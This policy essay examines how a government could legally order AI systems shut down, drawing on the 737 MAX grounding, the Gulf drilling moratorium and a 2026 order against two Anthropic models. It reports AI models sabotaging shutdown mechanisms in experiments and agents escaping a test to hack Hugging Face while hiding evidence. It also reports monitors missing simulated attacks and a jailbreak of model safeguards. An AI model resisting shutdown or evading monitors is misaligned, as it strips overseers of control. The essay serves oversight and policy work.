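# Designing a national power to shut down AI, and extending it to other countries

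## What a shutdown authority is, and what the smallest version must do

A national AI shutdown authority is a legal power to order a halt to an AI system or a whole kind of AI development. Governments have long had similar powers over aircraft and mines, but such powers over AI are rare and incomplete. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) found binding stop requirements in only seven of the forty AI laws, standards and company policies he surveyed. No country appears to have enacted a design that covers every step from the shutdown order to the restart.

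Training builds a model, and inference is running the finished model to produce answers or actions. A model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on hardware it owns or rents, while anyone can download the weights of an open model. Frontier models are the most capable general models at a given time. Compute is the processing power that training and inference use. An AI agent is a model with access to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that let it take actions as well as describe them.

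### Authority and capability

A government needs both the legal power to order a shutdown and shutdown capability, the technical means by which a developer or data-centre operator can carry out the order. Suppose a minister lawfully orders a dangerous model offline, but the developer published the weights a year ago and thousands of people hold copies. The model keeps running even though the order is valid. Or suppose a data-centre operator notices a tenant's system behaving strangely and could cut its power within minutes. The tenant insists that nothing is wrong, the contract forbids the operator from cutting the power, and no statute overrides the contract, so the operator has no legal right to act.

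One body can have the authority to order a shutdown while another has the ability to carry it out. Perez argues that a regulator may order a company to operate a control that the law requires the company to maintain. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would work this way. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, Homeland Security officials would issue the order, and the company would carry it out on servers the government has no direct access to.

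The capability to shut a model down also has to lie outside the model. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, whose experiments Perez reviews, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow shutdown. Most resisted more often when the researchers moved that instruction into the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above anything a user types. These dilemmas were contrived. In a benchmark of ordinary, benign scenarios, resistance to shutdown was among the rarer failures, at about 16%. But even 16% is far too high for a design that relies on the model's cooperation.

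A model on its own only produces output. A separate, conventional program turns that output into an email or a payment. An engineer can revoke that program's passwords or cut its connection, whatever the model produces. This control then needs protection from impostors. In one case Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges at the request of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

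### The Hugging Face incident

Several American bills respond to an incident in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. The models were undergoing an internal test of their hacking ability, with some safeguards deliberately turned off. *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part and that agents tried to hide or erase evidence of their actions. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. Some days later, OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and then deactivated the unreleased prototype involved. The AI Kill Switch Act followed two days after the disclosure, according to the dates in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband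 Breakfast, 2026).

No public official ordered either stop. Hugging Face could defend its own servers but could not switch off the agents. OpenAI could, but it had not yet connected its agents with the attack. No rule guaranteed that the government would hear of the attack, either. In an interview for The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Congressman Suhas Subramanyam complained that companies still report such incidents voluntarily.

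### Where AI can be stopped

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that strong AI systems run across many computers at once, so no single switch turns them off. There are several places to intervene, and different organisations control them.

| Point of control | Who controls it | What a stop there does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| User access | The developer, or the firm that offers the model inside its own product | Blocks one account, one pattern of use, or every customer | The model still runs for anyone whose access remains |
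| Inference | The developer or hosting company whose servers run the model | Ends new answers and new instructions | Instructions already issued; copies of an open model elsewhere |
| A training run | The developer, on hardware it owns or rents | Prevents the completion of a new model | Every finished model |
| The data centre | The data-centre or cloud operator, and the electricity utility | Takes the machines out of use | Copies in other data centres |
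| The chip supply | Chip makers, and governments that control exports | Limits new computing capacity | Chips that buyers already have |

The methods in the upper rows can be precise. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a product that can halt a single request, one agent or a customer's entire account by blocking the credentials an agent needs. The company says this works even against an agent that tries to evade it. Shutting down at the data centre is harder to get around but much less precise. It may cut off unrelated customers, and a sudden loss of power can corrupt the logs that investigators would want.

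Perez gives a more detailed list for agents, with six sites where one can be stopped: the model, the interfaces through which the agent's program reaches its tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. One deployment may therefore depend on three or four firms. If the deployer cuts off one tool, the program may retry or find another route. If the cloud operator shuts down the program's server, someone can start the program again elsewhere. Stopping an agent at any of the six sites does not undo the messages it has sent or the payments it has completed.

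Open weights create a different problem, because the developer has given up control of every copy that others hold. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, reflected this limit by defining a "full shutdown" as stopping the training run, the model, and all derivatives under the developer's control. An order to the developer cannot stop copies outside its control, so the government would have to go to whoever hosts them, if it could find them.

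Chips come last in the table because controls on their sale govern who acquires them but cannot stop a chip already in use. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that run only with a valid licence, so that a regulator could stop a system by declining to renew the licence. Axios notes that versions of this technology exist but would need strengthening against determined attempts to bypass them.

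### One system or a whole class

A shutdown order applies to one identified system. A halt covers a class of development or deployment, such as every training run above a certain amount of compute, and a pause is a halt intended to be temporary. Companies sometimes stop only part of the work on a system. In August 2026, OpenAI suspended the internal activities with Astra, a model then in development, that did not meet stricter security controls, but other work on the model continued. A headline could fairly have called this a pause, but that word would not have told readers which activities had stopped. This ambiguity is one reason a legal order has to specify exactly what must stop.

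*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) distinguishes the ability to halt frontier AI from the halt itself. The paper was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards human extinction as a likely result of the present course. It uses "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would make a halt possible on demand, and "Halt" for a global moratorium on frontier development and deployment that lasts until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophic risk. Barnett and Scher think the ability to halt should be uncontroversial even among people who see no need to use it. That seems overconfident, because a government could abuse an institution able to stop all frontier AI, and their own comparison of scenarios still gives the Off Switch a middling risk of locking the world into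 bad conditions.

The two kinds of stop place very different demands on a government. When it stops a single system, it knows whom to address, the evidence concerns something that system did or can do, and the developer can try to fix the fault. A halt also binds companies that have done nothing wrong, and must somehow reach developers the government does not know about. The case for a halt rests largely on a forecast about models nobody has built yet, and Barnett and Scher allow that the research needed before a restart might take decades. A country could sensibly adopt the power to stop a single system while rejecting the power to order a halt, and evidence for one may lend little support to the other.

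### Perez's four dimensions

Perez objects to the phrase "kill switch" because it makes stopping sound like a piece of engineering. He analyses a stop along four dimensions:

- *Technical affordances* are what can be interrupted: at which site, how quickly, and with what harm to others.
- *Interruption authority* concerns who may stop what, under which conditions and over whose objection.
- *Epistemic triggers* are the evidence or signals that justify intervening.
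- *Epistemic standing* concerns whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or contest a stop.

His simplest case is an escalator. It has a red button that anyone present may press, the danger is easy to see, and no expertise is needed. In February 2026, riders at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, passed a man caught at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, it stopped within about two minutes. If everyone has the power to stop something, people may not see it as their job to use it, which is a reason to give an AI shutdown authority to a named office with a duty to watch.

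A refinery is harder to shut down safely because an abrupt stop can cause a fire or a toxic release, so trained operators have to shut it down in a set order. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refinery employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge order one. In Perez's terms, the employee has standing and the operator has authority. In his third case, a railway, a passenger can raise the alarm, but the driver and the controllers must account for the other trains on the line.

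AI agents make all four dimensions difficult at once. They run at scattered sites, and no single firm controls them all. Knowledge of the danger is also scattered, because a hospital or a bank may see the harm first but be unable to inspect the model that caused it. Most of the evidence for a stop order comes from the company that would have to obey it.

The system may also distort that evidence. Hjalmar Wijk, chief scientist of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, helped investigate the Hugging Face attack using AI models similar to those involved. He told reporters that the models' analysis was often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning. Automated monitoring also misses attacks. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, half were never caught and only eight were caught every time. On those numbers, a law that required proof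 of sabotage before an official could act would often leave the official unable to act. OpenAI says its rebuilt monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the new system has not had to detect such an attack live.

### The six questions

The four dimensions are most useful for describing how a stop begins. Perez addresses what happens afterward in his proposals for reform. He argues that each emergency order should state its reasons and expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that it is necessary. The order should also set the conditions for resuming and name who may certify that the company has met them, and the people it affects should be able to get it reviewed promptly. Together with the four dimensions, these requirements lead to six questions, which apply to both an old power over aircraft and a new one over AI.

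1. *Who orders?* The law must name an official or body, and a company must be able to verify that an order really comes from it.
2. *What must stop?* The answer may be a single feature, a model, a training run or a class of development, but the company has to be able to tell what falls inside the order.
3. *On what trigger?* There must be an event or finding that permits the order, and some route by which the evidence reaches the official. Epistemic standing belongs here, since a trigger that only the developer can observe leaves the decision largely with the developer.
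4. *By what means?* Someone must hold a working control at the right point and be under a duty to use it.
5. *With what review?* A person or body other than the one that gave the order must be able to examine it, soon enough to matter to a company losing its customers.
6. *On what restart conditions?* The company needs to know what it must show, and to whom.

A "minimum viable" shutdown authority has the fewest parts needed to give a usable answer to all six questions. An answer is usable if the official could act on it in an emergency without first seeking new legislation or bargaining with the company, and a court could later check whether the official had kept to it. A statute that let a minister suspend any model at once, but left it entirely to the minister to decide whether and when the model could return, would fall short on the sixth question however well it answered the first. A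 licensing system or a new agency belongs in the minimum only if one of the six questions would have no usable answer without it.

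## Two older stopping powers: the Boeing 737 MAX grounding and the Gulf drilling moratorium

Governments have stopped whole classes of dangerous machinery before. In March 2019, aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX across most of the world within days. In 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, but a federal judge blocked the order less than four weeks later. The grounding applied to every aircraft of one design, much as a shutdown order might apply to every copy of one AI model. The moratorium is the closer precedent for a halt because it stopped a whole kind of activity, even by companies that had had no accident.

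### Three days in March 2019

On 29 October 2018 a 737-8 flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, issued an emergency directive about MCAS, part of the aircraft's flight-control software. The FAA warned that faulty sensor data could lead MCAS to force the aircraft into a dive, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2019). On 10 March 2019 a second 737-8, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

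According to Perez, China's regulator told its airlines to stop flying the 737 MAX commercially on 11 March, and the European Union's regulator and others followed on 12 March. The FAA had been reaffirming that the aircraft was safe, and Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) describes its grounding order of 13 March as a retreat from that position. By then, at least 42 other countries and the European regulator had acted, according to AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX*. On the same day, Boeing itself recommended suspending the worldwide fleet.

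By statute, the FAA's Administrator can issue an order that takes effect immediately after determining that there is an air safety emergency. Daniel Elwell, the acting Administrator, gave his reasons for the grounding in the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019). New information from the wreckage about the Ethiopian aircraft's configuration just after takeoff, together with refined satellite tracking of its flight path, pointed to similarities with the Lion Air crash. Elwell acted on the possibility that the two accidents shared a cause, without claiming to know what it was. That is a low threshold, but he tied it to physical evidence that others could examine.

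The order covered US airlines wherever they flew and anyone flying the aircraft in US territory. Aircraft already in the air could complete their "soonest planned landing" but could not take off again. The FAA could still permit flights without passengers for storage, repair or testing, and issue experimental certificates so that Boeing could try out design changes. An AI order would need a similar exception, because engineers would struggle to repair a model they were not allowed to run.

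An airline that disobeyed could lose its operating certificate, and an individual or small business faced a fine of up to $13,333 per flight. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. Unlike the emergency orders Perez proposes for AI, this one had no expiry date. It remained in force until the FAA decided the emergency was over, although the statute required the agency to begin a proceeding on the problem immediately.

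### Why regulators needed no new treaty

National regulators grounded the 737 MAX using their existing powers over their own airlines and airspace, without an order from any international body. Together, their bans also restricted airlines based in countries that had not acted, because those airlines could not fly the aircraft into countries that had.

Certification made the orders easy to write and to obey. The names "737-8" and "737-9" refer to designs that regulators have approved, and every aircraft has a registration and an airworthiness certificate, so an airline could not plausibly claim to be unsure whether the ban covered its aircraft. The FAA could also justify treating the two variants together because their designs were nearly identical.

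Regulators also had an established way to share accident information. Ethiopia led the investigation of its own crash, with support from the US accident investigator and the FAA. The FAA described this work to foreign regulators on 11 March in its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019). On 20 March the FAA (2019) wrote to them again about the similarities between the crashes. But sharing information did not lead regulators to agree on when to act. China and Europe had grounded the aircraft before the FAA had the evidence it relied on. They did not have to persuade Washington first, which is probably the main reason the grounding spread so quickly.

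### The return to service

The aircraft's return took far longer. The FAA spent 20 months reviewing the automated flight-control system. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), the notice that ended the grounding, sets out the steps. The agency found that the accidents had a common cause and that other aircraft of the same design were likely to have the same unsafe condition. In August 2020 it proposed an airworthiness directive, a binding instruction to correct the fault, and invited public comment. It approved Boeing's amended design on 17 November. The next day it issued the final directive and rescinded the grounding order.

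The rescission treated three groups of aircraft differently:

- Aircraft newly certified to the amended design could fly at once.
- Foreign-registered aircraft could enter US airspace again at once. The FAA kept the option of restricting them if their home regulator did not require the amended design or something at least as safe.
- Existing US aircraft stayed under the order until the directive appeared in the official gazette two days later. After that, each one needed the corrective work before it could fly.

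Lifting the grounding order did not by itself return any existing US 737 MAX to passenger service. Airlines also had to carry out maintenance and give pilots new training.

For foreign aircraft, the FAA relied on the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Under Article 33, countries recognise one another's airworthiness certificates if the standards behind them meet the treaty's minimum. Countries could ground the aircraft separately, but an orderly return to service across borders depended on this existing treaty.

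Perez points out that the FAA set no date for the fleet's return and did not wait for the accident investigations to finish. The FAA instead required proof that operators had removed the hazard. It did the same in 2013, when it grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents and allowed flights to resume once operators had modified the battery system. This is a good model for restart conditions because it separates the approval of a repair from the release of each machine that needs it. One weakness is that the agency responsible for the certification process, which Perez counts among the problems behind the 737 MAX crashes, also approved the repair. An AI law could avoid this by having someone other than the original evaluator check the fix.

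### The drilling moratorium in court

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. Oil poured from the well for almost three months. The President asked Interior Secretary Ken Salazar for a safety review within thirty days. Salazar released his report on 27 May and the next day ordered a six-month suspension of drilling, under a statute that allows offshore operations to be stopped if they threaten serious, irreparable or immediate harm. His department stopped work on 33 wells and froze new permits in water deeper than 500 feet.

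Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplies vessels to the drilling industry, sued on 7 June, and about 40 other companies joined the case. On 22 June, Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the moratorium with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Under US administrative law, an agency must show a rational connection between the facts it found and the action it chose. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010), Feldman concluded that Salazar had probably failed to do so.

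The safety report did not analyse the danger from the 33 rigs, most of which had passed a government inspection since the explosion. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" Feldman asked. The report discussed drilling beyond 1,000 feet, but the ban began at 500. Feldman also saw no sign that Salazar had considered suspending individual rigs until each met the new safety rules. The report also claimed that seven experts had peer-reviewed its recommendations. Five of them publicly rejected the blanket moratorium, because the draft they had reviewed proposed a narrower one covering only exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet.

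The government had some evidence of a wider weakness. In one study, the shear rams, which cut through the drill pipe to help close off a well in an emergency, failed on three of six rigs. Feldman could not see how this supported a limit of 500 feet. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge's Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) objected that he had ignored the emergency and Congress's intention that the government suspend drilling when necessary to protect the environment. In Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, David Guest, a lawyer for the environmental group, also used aviation as a comparison, but to argue the opposite of Feldman's point. He argued that if a 747 crashed, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it found the cause.

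The 737 MAX grounding supports Guest on timing and Feldman on scope. The FAA acted before it knew the cause, but it grounded only two nearly identical variants and gave evidence linking two crashes. Salazar stopped rigs belonging to many companies after one accident, without explaining what they had in common with the rig that failed.

### The second order and the appeal

The injunction stopped the moratorium only briefly. Six days after the ruling, an Interior official told industry representatives that a second moratorium was coming. One of them took this as a signal not to spend money on restarting. On 12 July Salazar withdrew the first order and issued another. Judge Leslie Southwick (2013) wrote in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* that the new order was the same "in scope and substance" but had a fuller explanation and more evidence. Salazar lifted the second moratorium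 on 12 October, several weeks early.

Feldman's court held the department in contempt and later awarded the companies about $530,000 in fees and costs. Southwick, writing for a majority of the appeals court, reversed the contempt finding. He reasoned that the injunction barred enforcement of the May order but did not forbid a new one. Judge Jennifer Elrod dissented in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2013), arguing that the majority read the injunction too narrowly. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as SCOTUSblog's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Jewell* (2013) records. Neither lower court decided whether the statute allowed a six-month moratorium on all deepwater drilling.

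Court review in this case was quick but gave the companies little relief. It forced the government to explain itself better. A law on AI shutdowns could specify whether an official may reissue an order that a court has blocked, and what new evidence the official would need.

### What the moratorium cost

Senator Mary Landrieu of Louisiana called the moratorium a "second economic disaster" for the region, in testimony that appears in the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*. Estimates of the job losses vary widely. *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), a September report by several federal agencies, put the temporary loss at up to 8,000 to 12,000 jobs. According to WBUR's *Feds* (2010), the agencies found no net loss in the region, partly because the clean-up created work, although the Interior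 Department had earlier suggested that as many as 23,000 jobs could be lost.

The economist Joseph Mason predicted the loss of 19,536 jobs in the Gulf region. He criticised the agencies for not disclosing their survey methods, and the oil industry's trade association publicised his complaint in API's *New Study* (2010). Broder and Krauss (2010), in *Job Losses Over Drilling Ban Fail to Materialize*, found less disruption than any of these forecasts. They counted oil-related unemployment claims in the hundreds and found that only two of the 33 rigs had left for other fields.

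Perez cites much higher figures from Hale's *The Moratorium and the Damage Done* (2018): roughly 60,000 Gulf Coast jobs lost and a fall of about 71% in deepwater permits. The jobs figure is five times the agencies' upper estimate and about three times Mason's. The moratorium cannot easily account for all of those losses, because the spill had closed nearly a third of the Gulf to fishing and new safety rules slowed drilling after the ban ended. The lawyer Adam Feinberg, in *Regulation of Offshore Drilling after the BP Spill*, argues that those rules prolonged the stoppage by more than four months. The 60,000 figure is therefore a poor basis for estimating the cost of an AI halt, but the dispute shows that an order's economic effects may continue after it is lifted.

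### Applying the precedents to AI

An order against every copy of one AI model would be easier to defend in court than a halt to all large training runs. Copies of a model have identical weights, so a dangerous fault in one is good evidence about the rest, at least where people use them in similar ways. If an American agency ordered the broader halt after a single company's accident, a court could ask what the other companies' models had in common with the one that failed, and why a narrower order would not have been enough. Congress could avoid much of this difficulty by defining in a statute what a halt covers, since the test Feldman applied governs agencies, not legislation.

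The two cases also suggest that a restart should depend on a condition more than on a date. Salazar's first order was set to end after six months, but the report behind it did not estimate how long the new safety measures would take to install. Six months could have been too long for some rigs and too short for others. The FAA's approach avoided that problem but left airlines unsure when they could fly the MAX again.

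The comparison is weakest on enforcement. An aircraft has to land, and a regulator can count the grounded fleet, but anyone holding a model's weights can copy them quickly and secretly. Perez notes that when the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete facial-recognition models, it had to rely on the companies' sworn statements that they had complied. Closing a country's airspace also has no close equivalent for AI, because people there can still use models running on foreign servers.

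One advantage of software over aircraft is that a company can repair it remotely. Perez describes a recall of about two million Teslas in which the manufacturer added driver-monitoring alerts and restrictions through an online update, without taking any cars off the road. The developer of a closed AI model could likewise correct it everywhere at once, though the developer of an open model could not.

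A regulator would still have to decide whether the correction worked, and AI lacks the certification record that aviation regulators could draw on. The FAA had an approved design to amend and long-established standards for testing the change. The two Anthropic models that the US government restricted in June 2026 had no comparable certificate to suspend or restore. Further training can also change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to the original fault, so it would not be enough for the model to pass the test it failed before. Until AI has something like a certification record, a restart order would have to specify tests for the original fault and broader checks for new ones.

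## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export control law to restrict two models made by Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, and within hours the company took both offline worldwide. No statute expressly gave federal officials the power to shut down an AI model. The department adapted a power meant to keep sensitive technology away from foreign militaries. It withdrew the order 18 days later.

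### From release to return

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block risky requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending software against attack.

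Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, "until further notice". He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). That night it disabled both models for every customer.

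Two weeks of meetings followed. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners could have access to Mythos 5.

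### How a nationality rule became a worldwide shutdown

Lutnick did not tell Anthropic to shut down either model, and under the order's terms American citizens could have kept using both. But export law treats anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as a foreign person, even if they live in the United States. Giving them controlled technology there is a "deemed export" to their home country.

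An online service can estimate a user's location, but it cannot infer citizenship from that. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Answering one prompt from a Canadian in Chicago could have broken the order, so the safe course was to block everyone. A restriction on users outside the United States would probably have let Anthropic keep more of the service running, although people can disguise their location.

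The shutdown also hurt people the government presumably wanted to help. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that cyber defenders lost access to the models. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein observed that the ban on foreign employees threatened to exclude some of the researchers best placed to fix the fault. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) says the sudden loss of access reportedly renewed efforts abroad to depend less on American technology.

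Anthropic could block one account or all of them, but it could not sort customers by the characteristic the order depended on. A shutdown order can therefore be only as narrow as the developer's controls allow, so officials need to know which groups of users the company can separate before they draft one.

### The legal basis

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Bloomberg published a copy of the letter on 16 June, so the provisions Lutnick relied on are public. The government has not published the letter, and Perez still describes its legal basis as unstated. It was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence, effective immediately. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls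 the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Lutnick cited two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce's own export regulations let it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for that concern, but finds no precedent for using it to justify a rule against every foreign person in every country.

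A more basic doubt is whether using a model is an export at all. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never receives the weights. Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to such access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought Commerce lacked the power to control it.

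Commerce could reply that access lets a rival copy a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that the deemed-export rule does not cover the runnable version of ordinary software, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that an answer containing working attack code might itself count as "technology", which the regulations define to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. This theory fits an order to block dangerous answers better than the order Lutnick gave, which restricted the models as a whole and named no controlled items that their answers would help anyone build.

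On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The company argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The court might have settled that question, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which made the suit much less urgent.

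### What Executive Order 14409 does

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of the models' hacking ability.

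Section 3(c) bars reading the framework as authority for compulsory licensing or approval before release. Section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched. The order therefore gave Lutnick no new powers, but he kept those he already held under export law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies a gap in the framework, since a major developer could decline to take part.

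The June letter made refusing to cooperate look riskier. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to approved customers at the government's request, though under protest, according to Perez. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress regards this as a formal practice of government approval. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that companies now know there are "tools at our disposal" if they avoid the voluntary route (S&P Global, 2026).

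### Other powers the government might use

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., 2024) ranks American statutes by how useful they would be for tracking and licensing advanced AI. It rates export controls, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the Defense Production Act as particularly promising, and the emergency provisions of the Communications Act as less so. Using these laws to stop a running model would be harder, and all four have serious gaps for that purpose.

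| Power | What it might stop | Where it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Export control law | Transfers of weights abroad or to foreign persons; perhaps foreign use of a model | Use by Americans; doubtful for remote access; exempts widely published software |
| IEEPA | Dealings in which a foreign person has an interest, including some cloud services | Purely domestic activity; "informational materials" |
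| Defense Production Act | Perhaps some computing work, if the President allocates the capacity to national defence | No express power to suspend a model |
| Communications Act, section 606 | Radio stations in a national emergency; wire networks in war or under threat of war | A model still running on its own servers; cuts off unrelated traffic |

IEEPA allows the President to act against foreign threats after declaring a national emergency. It is the basis for most American sanctions, and the Treasury already uses it to deny Russia certain cloud services. However, an amendment to the law bars controls on informational materials, and Legion argued that this protects Fable 5 and its answers. The Treasury also has no close equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

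The Defense Production Act lets the President put defence orders ahead of other contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers of very large models report on their training and safety tests, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023). A reporting requirement is much easier to justify under the Act than a shutdown order. The Act's reach depends on the definition of "national defense", which covers areas such as military production and homeland security, according to the Mercatus Center. A President could try to stop a training run by allocating its computing capacity elsewhere, but a court might well treat that as a shutdown.

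The gap in legal authority is widest for an emergency inside the country. If an American company's agents were attacking American hospitals, the government would have no obvious order to give under export law or IEEPA. In June, domestic users lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign ones.

### The dispute over the evidence

Lutnick gave no reason in his letter. The fullest account of the government's case came from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and Rozenshtein presents it alongside Anthropic's. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of writing prompts that gets past Fable 5's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export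 controls only after it refused.

Anthropic said on 12 June that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the jailbreak technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. After reviewing Amazon's report, it said that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model.

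If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 took almost nothing away from attackers. Anthropic ran the tests itself, and it had just filed for a stock market listing. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated in an open letter, according to Spencer Fane. Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, and he named Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the body that assesses models. Yet Anthropic reports that the same centre tested both the original and the revised safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is hard to see how the centre's work justified the order.

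Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse harmless requests more often during routine coding.

### Speed and the risk of arbitrary use

Rozenshtein considers the order's legal authority plausible, but he objects that Lutnick used it without any published standard, on disputed facts, against a company already fighting the administration in court. He argues that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the process. Anthropic accepts the need for such a power. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said days before the letter that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with safeguards against political favouritism.

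The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects to the order on rule-of-law grounds, including that people should be able to know the rules that bind them. On 11 June, no developer could have learned from any published rule that it might lose every customer over a narrow jailbreak. A rival with a similar model could not tell on 13 June whether it would face a similar order. A bipartisan group of House members asked the administration that question on 18 June, as Duncan (2026) reported in *The Washington Post*.

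The suspicion of political motives stems from an earlier dispute. In February, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk. Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies.

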